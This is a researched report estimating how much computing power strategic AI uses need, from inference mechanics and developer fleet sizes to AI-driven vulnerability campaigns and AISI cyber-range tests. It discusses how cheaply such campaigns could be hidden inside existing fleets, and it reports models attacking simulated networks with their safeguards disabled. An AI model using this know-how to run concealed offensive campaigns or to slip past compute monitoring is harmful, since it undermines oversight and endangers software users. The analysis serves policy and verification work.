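# How much computing power strategically significant uses of AI need, and which of them could be hidden

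## What is the compute footprint of a use of AI?

The AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants run on specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which companies install by the thousand in data centres. A developer uses these chips first to train a model and then to run it to produce output, which is called inference. Much inference serves paying customers, but some uses matter to national security. Searching software for vulnerabilities, working on a weapons-relevant design or attacking a hard research problem may take only a few runs that each use a lot of computing power. Automating AI research may take very many copies of a model working at once, plus more chips for the copies' experiments. The amount of computing power a use needs determines whether a company or state could do it on machines it already has, or would have to build something that outsiders could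 see.

The compute footprint of a use of AI is the computing power it takes, stated as a total, a peak rate, a duration and a place. The way a model handles text determines the size of the footprint.

### Reading, writing and batching

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, units that average roughly three quarters of an English word. It handles a request in two stages, prefill and decode. During prefill, it processes all the input tokens in parallel and stores intermediate results for each one in a working memory called the KV cache. During decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, reading the whole cache for each new token.

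Chips spend most of prefill on arithmetic and most of decode on moving data. To produce each token during decode, they must fetch the model's weights (the numbers set by training) from memory, which takes longer than the calculation that follows. Serving a single user's request would therefore leave most of the machine's arithmetic capacity idle. To avoid this, operators batch many requests together, so that one fetch of the weights produces the next token for all of them.

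Batching many users' requests together greatly increases a rack's output. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, models Kimi K2.6, an openly available model with a trillion weights, on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips, with requests of 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 tokens out. Moving all the weights through memory a thousand times, once per token of the answer, takes about 0.87 seconds however many users share the rack. With about 870 users, processing the requests and generating the answers takes about 1.3 seconds in total, and the rack produces 870,000 tokens. Beyond that number of users, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck and a bigger batch doesn't increase output per second. These figures assume ideal conditions. After calibrating against 111 benchmark runs of a related model, Epoch AI cut its estimate of the rack's output from 640,000 tokens a second to 400,000.

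A job may run alone on its own machine, perhaps because its owner wants to keep it separate from customers' traffic. It can then take far more machine time per token than if it were batched with other users' requests, unless it has enough parallel requests to fill a batch by itself.

Long contexts take more computing power for two reasons. Each user has a separate cache that grows with every token, so batching users together does not reduce the work of reading each cache. And in the attention step, where the model relates each token to the ones before it, the arithmetic grows with the square of the input length. In Epoch AI's model, lengthening the input from 8,000 to 25,000 tokens cuts the useful batch from about 870 users to 130. Averaged over the 3.4 million chips in the institute's wider estimate, output is roughly 5,900 tokens per second per chip with 8,000 tokens of input, 1,800 with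 25,000, and 150 with 128,000. Coding agents typically work at around 25,000 tokens and can run to several hundred thousand, so a count of output tokens is of little use for estimating computing power unless the context length is also known.

### Total, peak rate, duration and place

Total computing is best stated in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one chip in use for one hour. The chip is Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, unless another is named. The peak rate is the largest number of chips working at once, which also determines the electrical power needed. Duration is the time from start to finish, and place covers where the chips are and who controls them.

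A hypothetical job that needs 72,000 GPU-hours would take 30 days on 100 H100s or three days on 1,000. Finishing in a tenth of the time takes ten times as many chips and ten times the power, but the total GPU-hours stay the same, and so does the rental cost if the hourly price per GPU is fixed.

Adding hardware shortens a job only if the job can be split into parts. A model generates tokens in sequence, so at 35 tokens a second, which Epoch AI takes as the slowest speed users find acceptable, a single chain of a million tokens takes about eight hours, and adding a second rack doesn't shorten it. An operator can speed up a single chain by putting fewer users in each batch, but then each token takes more GPU-hours.

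Of the four dimensions, place constrains inference the least. Chips training a large model together must constantly exchange large volumes of data, while copies of a model answering separate requests exchange little. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) base a verification proposal on this difference. A group of, for example, 128 chips would have fast internal links, but its outside connection would have only enough bandwidth for the tokens of text inference, not for the updates that training must exchange. The proposal implies that an inference job can be split across a dozen buildings with little loss. Scher and Thiergart expect better methods of distributed training to make training less dependent on a single site too.

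Different observers would learn different parts of a footprint. In what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting, a data centre records what its chips did and shows that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden project, which tests the total. Someone who watches only a site's power supply can roughly estimate the peak rate and must guess at the rest.

### A few expensive runs, or many agents all the time

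Strategic uses of AI take two broad forms. The first is a campaign, a small number of very expensive runs toward a single goal, such as a proof or a working exploit. A campaign includes the failed runs and ends when the goal is reached or the money runs out. The second is a standing workforce of agent instances, which are running copies of a model that each work through a task with tools such as a code editor or a search engine.

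The 72,000 GPU-hour job is a campaign, so its owner can run it slowly on few chips or quickly on many. A developer that keeps 10,000 H100s busy with agents all year uses 87.6 million GPU-hours, and it would use as much compute as the hypothetical campaign in a little over seven hours. This developer can't get by with fewer chips by spreading the work over more time, because it wants a steady rate of work, and halving the chips would halve the number of agents it can run.

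Within either shape, there are several ways to use more inference on one problem. The model can reason for longer before it answers, which adds tokens in the compute-heavy writing stage and lengthens the context. It can attempt the problem many times, which takes compute in proportion to the number of attempts. The attempts are independent, so they can all run at once. Or several agents can divide the problem and pass results to one another, in which case each agent also has to read what the others wrote.

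*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys the methods behind such systems, including searching over alternative lines of reasoning and having a model criticise its own failed attempts and try again. It finds the clearest successes where an automatic check decides which outputs survive. FunSearch, for instance, has produced new mathematical results by running every program the model proposes through an evaluator. Self-criticism and search alone do not guarantee such success. Using compute for a thousand attempts is therefore worth much more where a machine can pick out the good one than where an expert has to read them all. The successful run can also account for a small part of the compute used in the whole campaign. Published work often gives neither figure, and the survey cites audits which found that evaluations of agents frequently leave out cost.

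### Customers, staff and training

A developer can use the same chips to run the same model for customers, for its own staff, or as part of training. Customers send requests through an app or a paid API, and the inference needed to answer them is the developer's serving load. Staff use the models to write code or run agents on internal research. Training also involves inference, because in reinforcement learning a model produces large numbers of attempts for a program to score.

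A developer bills its customers for using a model, but not its own staff or training runs. Its revenue therefore doesn't directly measure those two uses, and an estimate in dollars has to price them as if someone had bought them. They are also harder to monitor, because they don't go through the public service. Scher and Thiergart regard monitoring inference as critical to many policy goals but difficult, since the monitor would have to know of every running copy.

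### From dollars to GPU-hours to megawatts

Many estimates of what a use of AI costs come in dollars at the developer's public price. Two conversions turn them into chips and power:

- GPU-hours (at most) = dollars at the public price ÷ 3.50
- average megawatts = GPU-hours ÷ hours of running × 0.0013

The first conversion, between dollars and GPU-hours, assumes that an H100 rents for about $3.50 an hour. A developer's price also has to cover staff, idle capacity and any profit, so unless the developer sells below cost, a $1,000 bill pays for at most 286 GPU-hours. The second conversion assumes that one H100, with its share of the server and the building, draws about 1.3 kilowatts. Under these assumptions, the hypothetical job costs $252,000 and draws 0.13 megawatts if it runs for a month, or 1.3 megawatts if it runs for three days.

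| Bill at public price | GPU-hours, at most | H100s, if spread over 30 days | Average power |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 2,900 | 4 | 5 kW |
| $1 million | 286,000 | 400 | 0.5 MW |
| $100 million | 28.6 million | 40,000 | 52 MW |
| $1 billion | 286 million | 400,000 | 520 MW |

There is no single market price for an H100-hour. Rates differ by provider, type of service and contract, which S&P Global Energy gave as its reason for launching daily GPU rental price assessments in late 2026. The closest check on $3.50 comes from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). In mid-October 2026, an index of completed rentals stood at $2.74, while the median of 36 advertised rates was $3.53. EconoTimes is a small outlet and does not name either index, but other prices fall both above and below its two figures. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud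 Operator Hikes Prices* reports that the cloud company Nebius raised its list price from $3.85 to $4.50 on 1 October. Amazon's cloud charges $5.97 for capacity that customers reserve and prepay, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), a consultancy's page updated in October 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* gives lower prices for one-year contracts, at $1.70 in October 2025 and $2.35 by March 2026.

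$3.50 is a fair figure for the price a newcomer would see advertised, but a large buyer pays less. The same money buys more GPU-hours at a lower price, so an error in the price changes the ceiling. It rises by 28 per cent at $2.74, doubles at $1.70, and falls by about two fifths at Amazon's price.

The price also changes quickly. The composite index in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* fell from $6.62 in the second half of 2023 to about $2.80 in mid-2025 and stayed near there until March 2026. 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, used figures from the trading platform Ornn to report that the H100's rental price rose from $2.69 to $3.28 in the month to 7 September 2026, because buyers who could not get newer chips turned to older ones.

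The gap between what developers charge and what their chips cost is a larger source of uncertainty. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI serves its GPT models at a gross margin of 50 per cent, which would put the true GPU-hours at no more than half the ceiling. The gap may be much wider for short requests on busy machines. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* puts the cost of running open models on rented chips at $0.12 to $0.35 per million output tokens at full utilisation, whereas Kimi K2.6 sells for $4.00. Yet Epoch AI guesses that Kimi K2.6 sells close to cost. Partly idle machines and contexts far longer than the benchmark's would explain some of that disagreement, but probably not all of it. The ceiling could well be ten times too high.

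The estimate could also be too low. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips 2026) describes a year in which GPU rents rose while token prices fell, pushed down by cheap open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. It concludes that the industry's costs exceed what it can charge. This argument concerns the industry as a whole and does not show that any particular model sells for less than the cost of the chips it runs on. But a developer that charged half its chip costs would be using twice the GPU-hours the formula gives, or four times the formula's figure if it also paid only $1.70 an hour. A flat monthly subscription fee has no fixed relation to use, so the conversion starts from the posted price per token.

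The power figure of 1.3 kilowatts per H100 is a working assumption, but a less uncertain one. The H100 in its usual server form can draw up to 700 watts by itself, and processors, memory, networking and cooling make up the rest. Heavier loads or poor cooling would raise the figure and lighter loads would lower it, perhaps by a quarter either way.

Benzinga's *IREN Q1 2027 Earnings Call Transcript* provides a rough commercial check. IREN, which builds data centres and rents out the chips in them, reported contracts worth $22 million a year per megawatt over five years and more than $40 million on a shorter term. A megawatt of H100s, each renting for $3.50 an hour and using 1.3 kilowatts, would earn about $24 million a year, close to the five-year figure. The match is looser than it looks because IREN counts only the power of the computing equipment, without cooling, and much of its capacity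 consists of newer chips. The check also tests the rent and the power together, so an error in one could cancel an error in the other. Newer chips do more work per watt, so a fleet built from them would need fewer megawatts than the formula gives for the same work.

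## How much AI serving capacity already exists?

A job of 72,000 GPU-hours would keep a cloud company with 1,000 H100s busy for three days, but the chips OpenAI uses to serve customers could finish it in about five minutes. Epoch AI has published most of the estimates needed for such comparisons, covering both the output the world's chips could produce and the fleets that individual developers use.

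### World inference capacity

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated how many tokens a second the world's newest chips could generate. The estimate covers the GB200 and GB300, two versions of Nvidia's Blackwell generation. By the end of 2025, Nvidia had sold about 3.4 million of these chips, enough to fill 27,000 GB200 racks and 21,000 GB300 racks with 72 chips each. The chips had roughly 40 per cent of the computing power of all AI chips. Epoch AI assumed that every rack serves the open model Kimi K2.6, worked out the output of one rack, and multiplied it by the number of racks.

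Real racks run slower than their rated speeds, so Epoch AI estimated three corrections from benchmark runs that the consulting firm SemiAnalysis had published for the closely related model Kimi K2.5. In the best fit, chips reach 65 per cent of their rated arithmetic speed and 30 per cent of their rated memory speed, and lose 5 milliseconds at each step. The memory figure is low partly because it includes the time spent passing data between chips. Before these corrections, the calculation overestimated the speed of the benchmark runs fivefold on average. The error was smaller in the runs with the highest output, which most resemble a busy data centre. But even those runs used far fewer chips than a full rack, so the corrected figure for a full rack is an extrapolation.

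With the corrections, the racks together could generate about 20 billion output tokens a second if each request has 8,000 input tokens, 6 billion if each has 25,000, and 500 million if each has 128,000.

Current traffic is closer to the long end. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) says that long sessions with coding agents now dominate commercial inference. Yet 500 million tokens a second is probably too low for such sessions, because Epoch AI assumes that the chips must process the whole input of every request. An agent's next request mostly repeats its last one, and a provider that has kept the cache can skip the repeated part. In the dataset that Quilici and colleagues released for testing chips on agent work, more than 95 per cent of the input is already in the cache. The chips still have to read that cache for every new token, so long contexts still slow them down, but less than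 in the May estimate.

Other simplifications make the estimate too high. Leading commercial models probably need more computing per token than Kimi K2.6. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, costs 7.5 times as much per output token. If Epoch AI's guesses about the profit margins on the two models are right, GPT-5.5 takes almost four times as much chip time per token. The estimate also counts every chip sold as installed and serving text, although many chips train models and some have not yet reached a working data centre.

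On the other hand, the estimate leaves out the remaining 60 per cent of the world's AI computing power, which includes older Nvidia chips and the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves.

### Why capacity for agents grew faster than computing power

Raw computing power is also a poor guide to how fast capacity grows. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) proposed an index that accounts for memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic speed. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* applied the index to all AI chips sold so far and found that capacity for agent work had grown 4.6-fold, while peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, a common measure of computing power, had grown 2.6-fold.

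*Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian-language summary of the finding, gives a 90 per cent interval for the growth in agent capacity of a factor of 4.2 to 5.1 between the second quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. The index estimates how many requests a chip can handle at once when each request has 262,000 tokens already in the cache and adds about 1,000 new ones.

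Under this load, a chip does little arithmetic on the input, since earlier steps have already processed nearly all of it. The chip mainly needs enough memory to hold many large caches, and enough memory speed to reread them for every new token. Fast links between chips also help, because a rack can spread one copy of the model over many chips and keep more memory free for caches. The GB300 has more memory, faster memory and faster links than older chips. By Li's index, one GB300 has eight times the agent capacity of an H200 (an H100 with more memory), while its lead in 8-bit arithmetic is much smaller.

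By mid-2026, Blackwell chips provided about 73 per cent of the world's agent capacity but only 50 per cent of its peak computing power, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*. They could therefore do about 2.7 times as much agent work per unit of computing power as the other chips. So the 60 per cent of computing power omitted from the May estimate would have raised agent capacity by perhaps half, rather than more than doubling it.

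The index measures what the hardware could do with good software. In a test with the newer model Kimi K3, the GB300 reached about half the calculated output. The growth rate would be unchanged if every chip fell short by the same proportion, but if software for new chips lags behind software for old ones, real capacity has grown less than 4.6-fold.

Growth will probably slow too. Nvidia's next platform brings only about a 2.2-fold gain per chip over the GB300. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold in the same quarter of 2025. If yearly additions keep growing at that rate, growth in total capacity will gradually fall towards 3.3-fold a year, close to the 3.4-fold that Epoch AI projected in May for both short and long requests.

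### The fleets of five developers

A developer can divert only the chips it controls, so most strategic uses are best compared with one company's fleet. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the fleets of five leading developers at the end of 2025, including rented chips. Because fleets mix different chips, their sizes are given in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic.

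| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 (median) | 90 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

OpenAI has disclosed that its capacity was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts this power into chips by assuming that each year's additions matched the mix of chips Nvidia had been selling a few months before. The 1.9 gigawatts may include cooling, and the delay between Nvidia selling chips and those chips coming into use is uncertain. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion in 2025 gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents,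 which is close to the power-based estimate. Because this calculation uses rental prices instead of power, the match is good evidence that the estimate is roughly right.

The other estimates rest on weaker evidence, except the one for SpaceXAI, which had most of its chips at two known sites in Memphis. Google and Meta own far more chips than their AI labs use, and Epoch AI has to guess how each company divides them between its lab, its advertising and recommendation systems and, at Google, cloud customers. The estimate for Anthropic starts from a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI had reason to understate a competitor's capacity. But a total above one million H100-equivalents is plausible, because Epoch AI estimates that a single Amazon campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, held 470,000, and Anthropic also rents many chips elsewhere.

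OpenAI used about half of its 2025 computing power to serve customers and the other half for research and development, including training. On that basis, its serving fleet at the end of the year was about 870,000 H100-equivalents. This figure probably excludes the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers. Those chips could increase OpenAI's total by up to 25 per cent, but OpenAI may not be able to reassign them to other work.

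The five developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which 12 to 16 million were operating. It also estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the operating total. The five medians in the table add up to 6.1 million, which is 38 per cent of 16 million or 51 per cent of 12 million. The combined share would reach half only if new chips took about six months to enter service, which would put the operating total near 12 million. The other chips probably run open models, smaller developers' products, image and video generators, and recommendation systems.

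For 2026, only forecasts are available. According to Epoch AI, some outside analysts expect OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5 to 6 gigawatts each by the end of the year. Because new chips are more efficient, that suggests about four times the computing power of a year earlier, or about 7 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI. Chip shipments make this growth plausible. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom alone shipped Google-designed chips equal to 2 million H100s, more than OpenAI's fleet nine months earlier.

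### China's stock of chips

Chinese developers have much smaller fleets, so the same use would take a larger share of their capacity. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million, and that these made up roughly a third of the country's total. That implies China had about 2 million H100-equivalents, a tenth of what chipmakers had sold worldwide and only slightly more than OpenAI alone used.

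The published range covers only the smuggled chips. If the count of legal imports and Chinese-made chips, about 1.3 million, were exactly right, the total would be between 1.6 and 2.9 million. Any error in that count would widen the range. Smuggling is hard to measure because the evidence is indirect. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia between April 2024 and June 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap fits known smuggling cases but does not prove that the servers held restricted chips.

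China's AI chips are split among several companies. A job needing 17,000 chips would take one per cent of OpenAI's fleet, but more than four per cent of the fleet of a Chinese company with a fifth of the country's chips. Chinese developers also seem to have less paid work for their chips. Stewart reports that six leading Chinese AI companies together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. The gap in serving load is probably smaller than the gap in revenue, because Chinese models tend to be cheaper to use.

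### The shortage

Demand for inference seems to be growing much faster than supply. Epoch AI has no direct measure of demand, but the number of tokens Google processes and the newsletter Exponential View's worldwide token count have both grown about tenfold a year. If supply grows 3.4-fold a year, the ratio of demand to supply nearly triples each year.

These counts do not show that the world had run out of capacity by May 2026. Exponential View's total was around 5 billion tokens a second, including input, which the Blackwell racks could have handled at short and medium context lengths. The counts also mix tokens from large and small models, so a tenfold rise in tokens may need much less than a tenfold rise in computing. Capacity would become tight if many people used agents heavily. Epoch AI calculated that if every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta,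 or as some engineers at Apple are allowed to, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. The racks could supply only 500 million at the longest context length.

By autumn 2026, companies were rationing chips internally. *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by the Hindustan Times, describes disputes at Google over which projects should get them. Noam Shazeer, whom Google had paid $2.7 billion to bring back in 2024, told one of his teams that the company had cut the team's allocation in favour of another project, and left for OpenAI shortly afterwards. Google co-founder Sergey Brin sometimes overrides the formal process to move computing power to projects he considers important.

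Demand for Anthropic's coding agent contributed to frequent outages, and the company, short of computing capacity, cut customers' usage quotas at peak hours. It then leased more than 300 megawatts from SpaceX, the parent company of its rival SpaceXAI. It also asked Meta for chips, but Meta decided not to provide them for now. Smaller companies face multiyear contracts, with up to 30 per cent of the price due in advance.

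Some of this scarcity comes from hoarding. Hindustan Times reports that some companies sign contracts for more capacity than they need, and some startups have had to resell what they could not use. Some chips may therefore sit idle even when there is a shortage of chips to rent. Anthropic also has quotas that apply only at peak hours, which suggests that it has spare capacity at other times of day. A job without a deadline could use that capacity.

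### One minute and one per cent

The following sections compare uses of AI with OpenAI's serving fleet at the end of 2025, which had 870,000 H100-equivalents. The fleet provides about 14,500 GPU-hours per minute. One per cent of it is about 8,700 H100-equivalents, which draw around 9.5 megawatts if serving uses half of OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts.

| Part of OpenAI's serving fleet | GPU-hours | Rental cost at $3.50 an hour |
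|---|---|---|
| All of it for one minute | 14,500 | $51,000 |
| All of it for one hour | 870,000 | $3 million |
| One per cent for one day | 209,000 | $730,000 |
| One per cent for 30 days | 6.3 million | $22 million |
| One per cent for a year | 76 million | $267 million |

If half the fleet serves customers, one minute is between 10,400 and 18,200 GPU-hours, depending on the size of the fleet. The table probably makes a use look larger than it would be for OpenAI today, for two reasons. First, one minute would be about 58,000 GPU-hours if the forecasts for the end of 2026 are right and half the fleet still serves customers. Second, H100-equivalents understate what new chips can do for agents. Epoch AI counts a Blackwell chip as about 2.5 H100-equivalents, but by Li's index a GB300, which is a Blackwell chip, does the agent work of eight H200s. An agent job that would take 8,000 hours on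 H200s could therefore take 1,000 hours on GB300s, or about 2,500 of the GPU-hours in the table.

Even by the 2025 yardstick, a campaign costing $1 million at a developer's public price would use the whole serving fleet for at most 20 minutes, or one per cent of it for about 33 hours. A $100 million campaign would use the whole fleet for at most 33 hours, or one per cent of it for four and a half months.

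## How much compute does finding software vulnerabilities take?

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use to crash a program, steal data or take over a machine. An exploit is a program that uses such a flaw. Software makers want to find vulnerabilities before attackers do, and a state may want a private stock of them. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that several searches for vulnerabilities by Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release to the general public, had cost $10,000 to $20,000 each. That would pay for less than half a minute of OpenAI's serving fleet.

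### The cost of one search

The clearest example is a search of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic ran Mythos Preview on OpenBSD about a thousand times for under $20,000 in total. The most serious of the several dozen findings was a 27-year-old flaw that would let an attacker crash OpenBSD machines over a network. The run that found it cost less than $50.

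Carlini and colleagues point out that nobody could have known beforehand which run would find the flaw, so anyone who wanted it would have had to pay for the other runs as well as the successful $50 one. The average run cost about $20, and the whole campaign cost about $20,000, roughly 400 times as much as the successful run. That money also paid for the campaign's other, less serious findings, and it comes to a few hundred dollars per finding.

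One campaign is weak evidence about what the next will cost. If every run had the same chance of finding a flaw this serious, one success in a thousand runs would be consistent, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with a true rate anywhere from 1 in 180 to 1 in 40,000. At $20 a run, the expected cost of another such flaw would be between about $3,600 and $800,000. Anthropic also chose which campaigns to describe, and probably left out its least successful ones.

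Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a library that nearly every major video service uses, cost roughly $10,000 and found several important flaws. Mythos Preview also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg.

Writing an exploit for a flaw costs extra, on top of finding it. Starting from known, patched flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, the model produced one working exploit in less than a day for under $2,000. The researchers picked this example from 40 attempts, more than half of which succeeded. If all 40 attempts cost $2,000 each, the average cost per working exploit was under $4,000.

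At $3.50 per GPU-hour, the OpenBSD campaign's $20,000 pays for at most 5,700 GPU-hours, which OpenAI's serving fleet at the end of 2025 could supply in about 24 seconds. The same fleet could supply the compute for the FFmpeg search in 12 seconds and for the Linux exploit in two to three seconds. Spread over a week, the OpenBSD campaign would need 34 H100s and draw 44 kilowatts. It is also cheap enough to run through ordinary commercial accounts, the kind attackers used for an espionage campaign in 2025.

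The true figure would be higher if Anthropic counted only the cost of its chips. At $1.70 per GPU-hour, the campaign would have taken about 11,800 GPU-hours, or 49 seconds of the fleet's time. Even if users paid only 5 to 10 per cent of Mythos Preview's true cost, the OpenBSD campaign would have taken only four to eight minutes of the fleet's time. One reader made that claim about AI models in general in the comments under Slashdot's *GPT-5.5 Matches Heavily Hyped Mythos Preview In New Cybersecurity Tests* (2026), but it is unverified and extreme.

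### How success grows with the token budget

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how much better a model performs with a larger budget. Some of its tests use cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model must attack through many linked steps. Attacking a network differs from finding a flaw in source code, but AISI publishes success rates for stated budgets.

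One range, called The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert 20 hours. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. It finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Anthropic's earlier model Claude Opus 4.6. Its results were still improving when the tokens ran out. A few weeks later, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

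An attempt of this size is cheap. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts a 100-million-token run with Opus 4.6 at about $85, or at most 24 GPU-hours. If attempts are independent and 30 per cent succeed, seven attempts would cost about $600 and give a 92 per cent chance of at least one success. Mythos Preview probably costs more per token than Opus 4.6, but even at five times the price, seven attempts would cost only about $3,000.

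Tests with small token budgets can underestimate what a model can do. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model AISI tested finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. On narrower tasks, the best models could reliably complete work that takes an expert about two hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and raising the limit to 50 million extended this to about 14 hours.

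Larger budgets bring diminishing returns, however. In the tests behind *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which AISI ran with the security company Irregular, the models' success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. If a doubling added five points, going from 50 to 70 per cent would take 16 times as many tokens. Raising the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens let the models solve about another 8 per cent of the tasks. At the higher limit, the average run cost around $10 and none cost more than $60.

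Irregular proposes judging such spending by the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. The campaign is the right unit for OpenBSD for the same reason: failed attempts count too. The cost per success is high when budgets are too small for any run to finish, falls as more runs succeed, and rises again when most of the extra tokens go to stuck runs. A well-planned campaign would therefore stop hopeless runs early and start new ones.

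The number of tokens a longer job would need is less certain. AISI found that token use grows roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. By that rule, a 40-hour job would need about 60 million tokens, twice the 30 million for The Last Ones. But AISI also gives rough figures that rise much faster, from millions of tokens for an hour of human work to billions for a week. At Opus 4.6's price on the range, 60 million tokens cost about $50 and five billion about $4,300, so even the higher estimate is below the cost of the OpenBSD campaign.

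The newest results come from Zero Energy, a harder network than The Last Ones. It has stronger security, and its designers did not plant a route for the attacker to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

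GPT-6 Astra's median cost was $429 over 42.6 hours, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's was $168 over 15.4 hours, using 73.1 million tokens. The GPT-6.2 Astra figures correspond to at most 48 GPU-hours, or about three H100s running throughout. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

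These conditions were easier than an attacker would face. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was responding to the attack, and a configuration error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended. A failed attack on a real network can also alert the defenders, whereas someone searching a copy of a program on their own machine can fail many times without anyone noticing. The cost of the whole campaign is therefore a better guide for code searches than for attacks on live networks.

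### Searching ten thousand codebases

A state might want to search most of the software that its rivals or its own economy depend on. Suppose it searches 10,000 codebases at $20,000 each, for a total of $200 million, or about 57 million GPU-hours. Spread over a year, the work would use roughly 6,500 H100s, less than one per cent of OpenAI's serving fleet, and draw 8.5 megawatts. Finishing in a month would take 79,000 H100s, or 9 per cent of the fleet, and about 100 megawatts. Most runs take hours rather than weeks, so their length would not rule out the faster schedule.

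The $20,000 per codebase is an assumption taken from one operating system, and the true average could be far from it in either direction.

| Assumed cost per codebase | Total for 10,000 | GPU-hours, at most | Average power over a year | Average power over 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $140 | $1.4 million | 400,000 | 0.06 MW | 0.7 MW |
| $2,000 | $20 million | 5.7 million | 0.85 MW | 10 MW |
| $20,000 | $200 million | 57 million | 8.5 MW | 103 MW |
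| $200,000 | $2 billion | 570 million | 85 MW | 1,030 MW |

In another of Anthropic's tests, Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview once on each of about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects. If each run cost $20, as the OpenBSD runs did, the average was about $140 per project, the lowest of these figures. The model took complete control of ten fully patched programs, so even a shallow search of many projects can produce serious results.

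Large and well-defended software costs more to search. Anthropic scanned the Linux kernel several thousand times. At $20 a run, that would come to $60,000 or more. The scans found flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but the model could not turn any of them into a working exploit.

A programme would also have to repeat its searches as software changes and better models appear. *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (Willison, 2026) reports the software writer Drew Breunig's argument that defenders must spend more tokens finding exploits than attackers will spend using them. If both sides accepted this reasoning, each increase in one side's budget would push up the other's, and $20,000 would be only a starting point. AISI's finding about diminishing returns suggests a limit to this race, since each further gain costs twice as much as the last. Falling prices weaken that limit,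 though. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost 60 per cent less than GPT-6 Astra's.

Writing an exploit for every codebase, at up to $4,000 each, would add at most $40 million, or a fifth of the search budget. But that price is for exploiting known flaws in a single system, and unknown flaws in better-defended software could cost far more to exploit.

Anthropic has already run a programme about a tenth of this size. The programme scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects over several months, according to Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws*. If each scan had cost $20,000, all of them together would have taken less than five hours on the 1.19 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI attributes to Anthropic.

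### Are the findings real?

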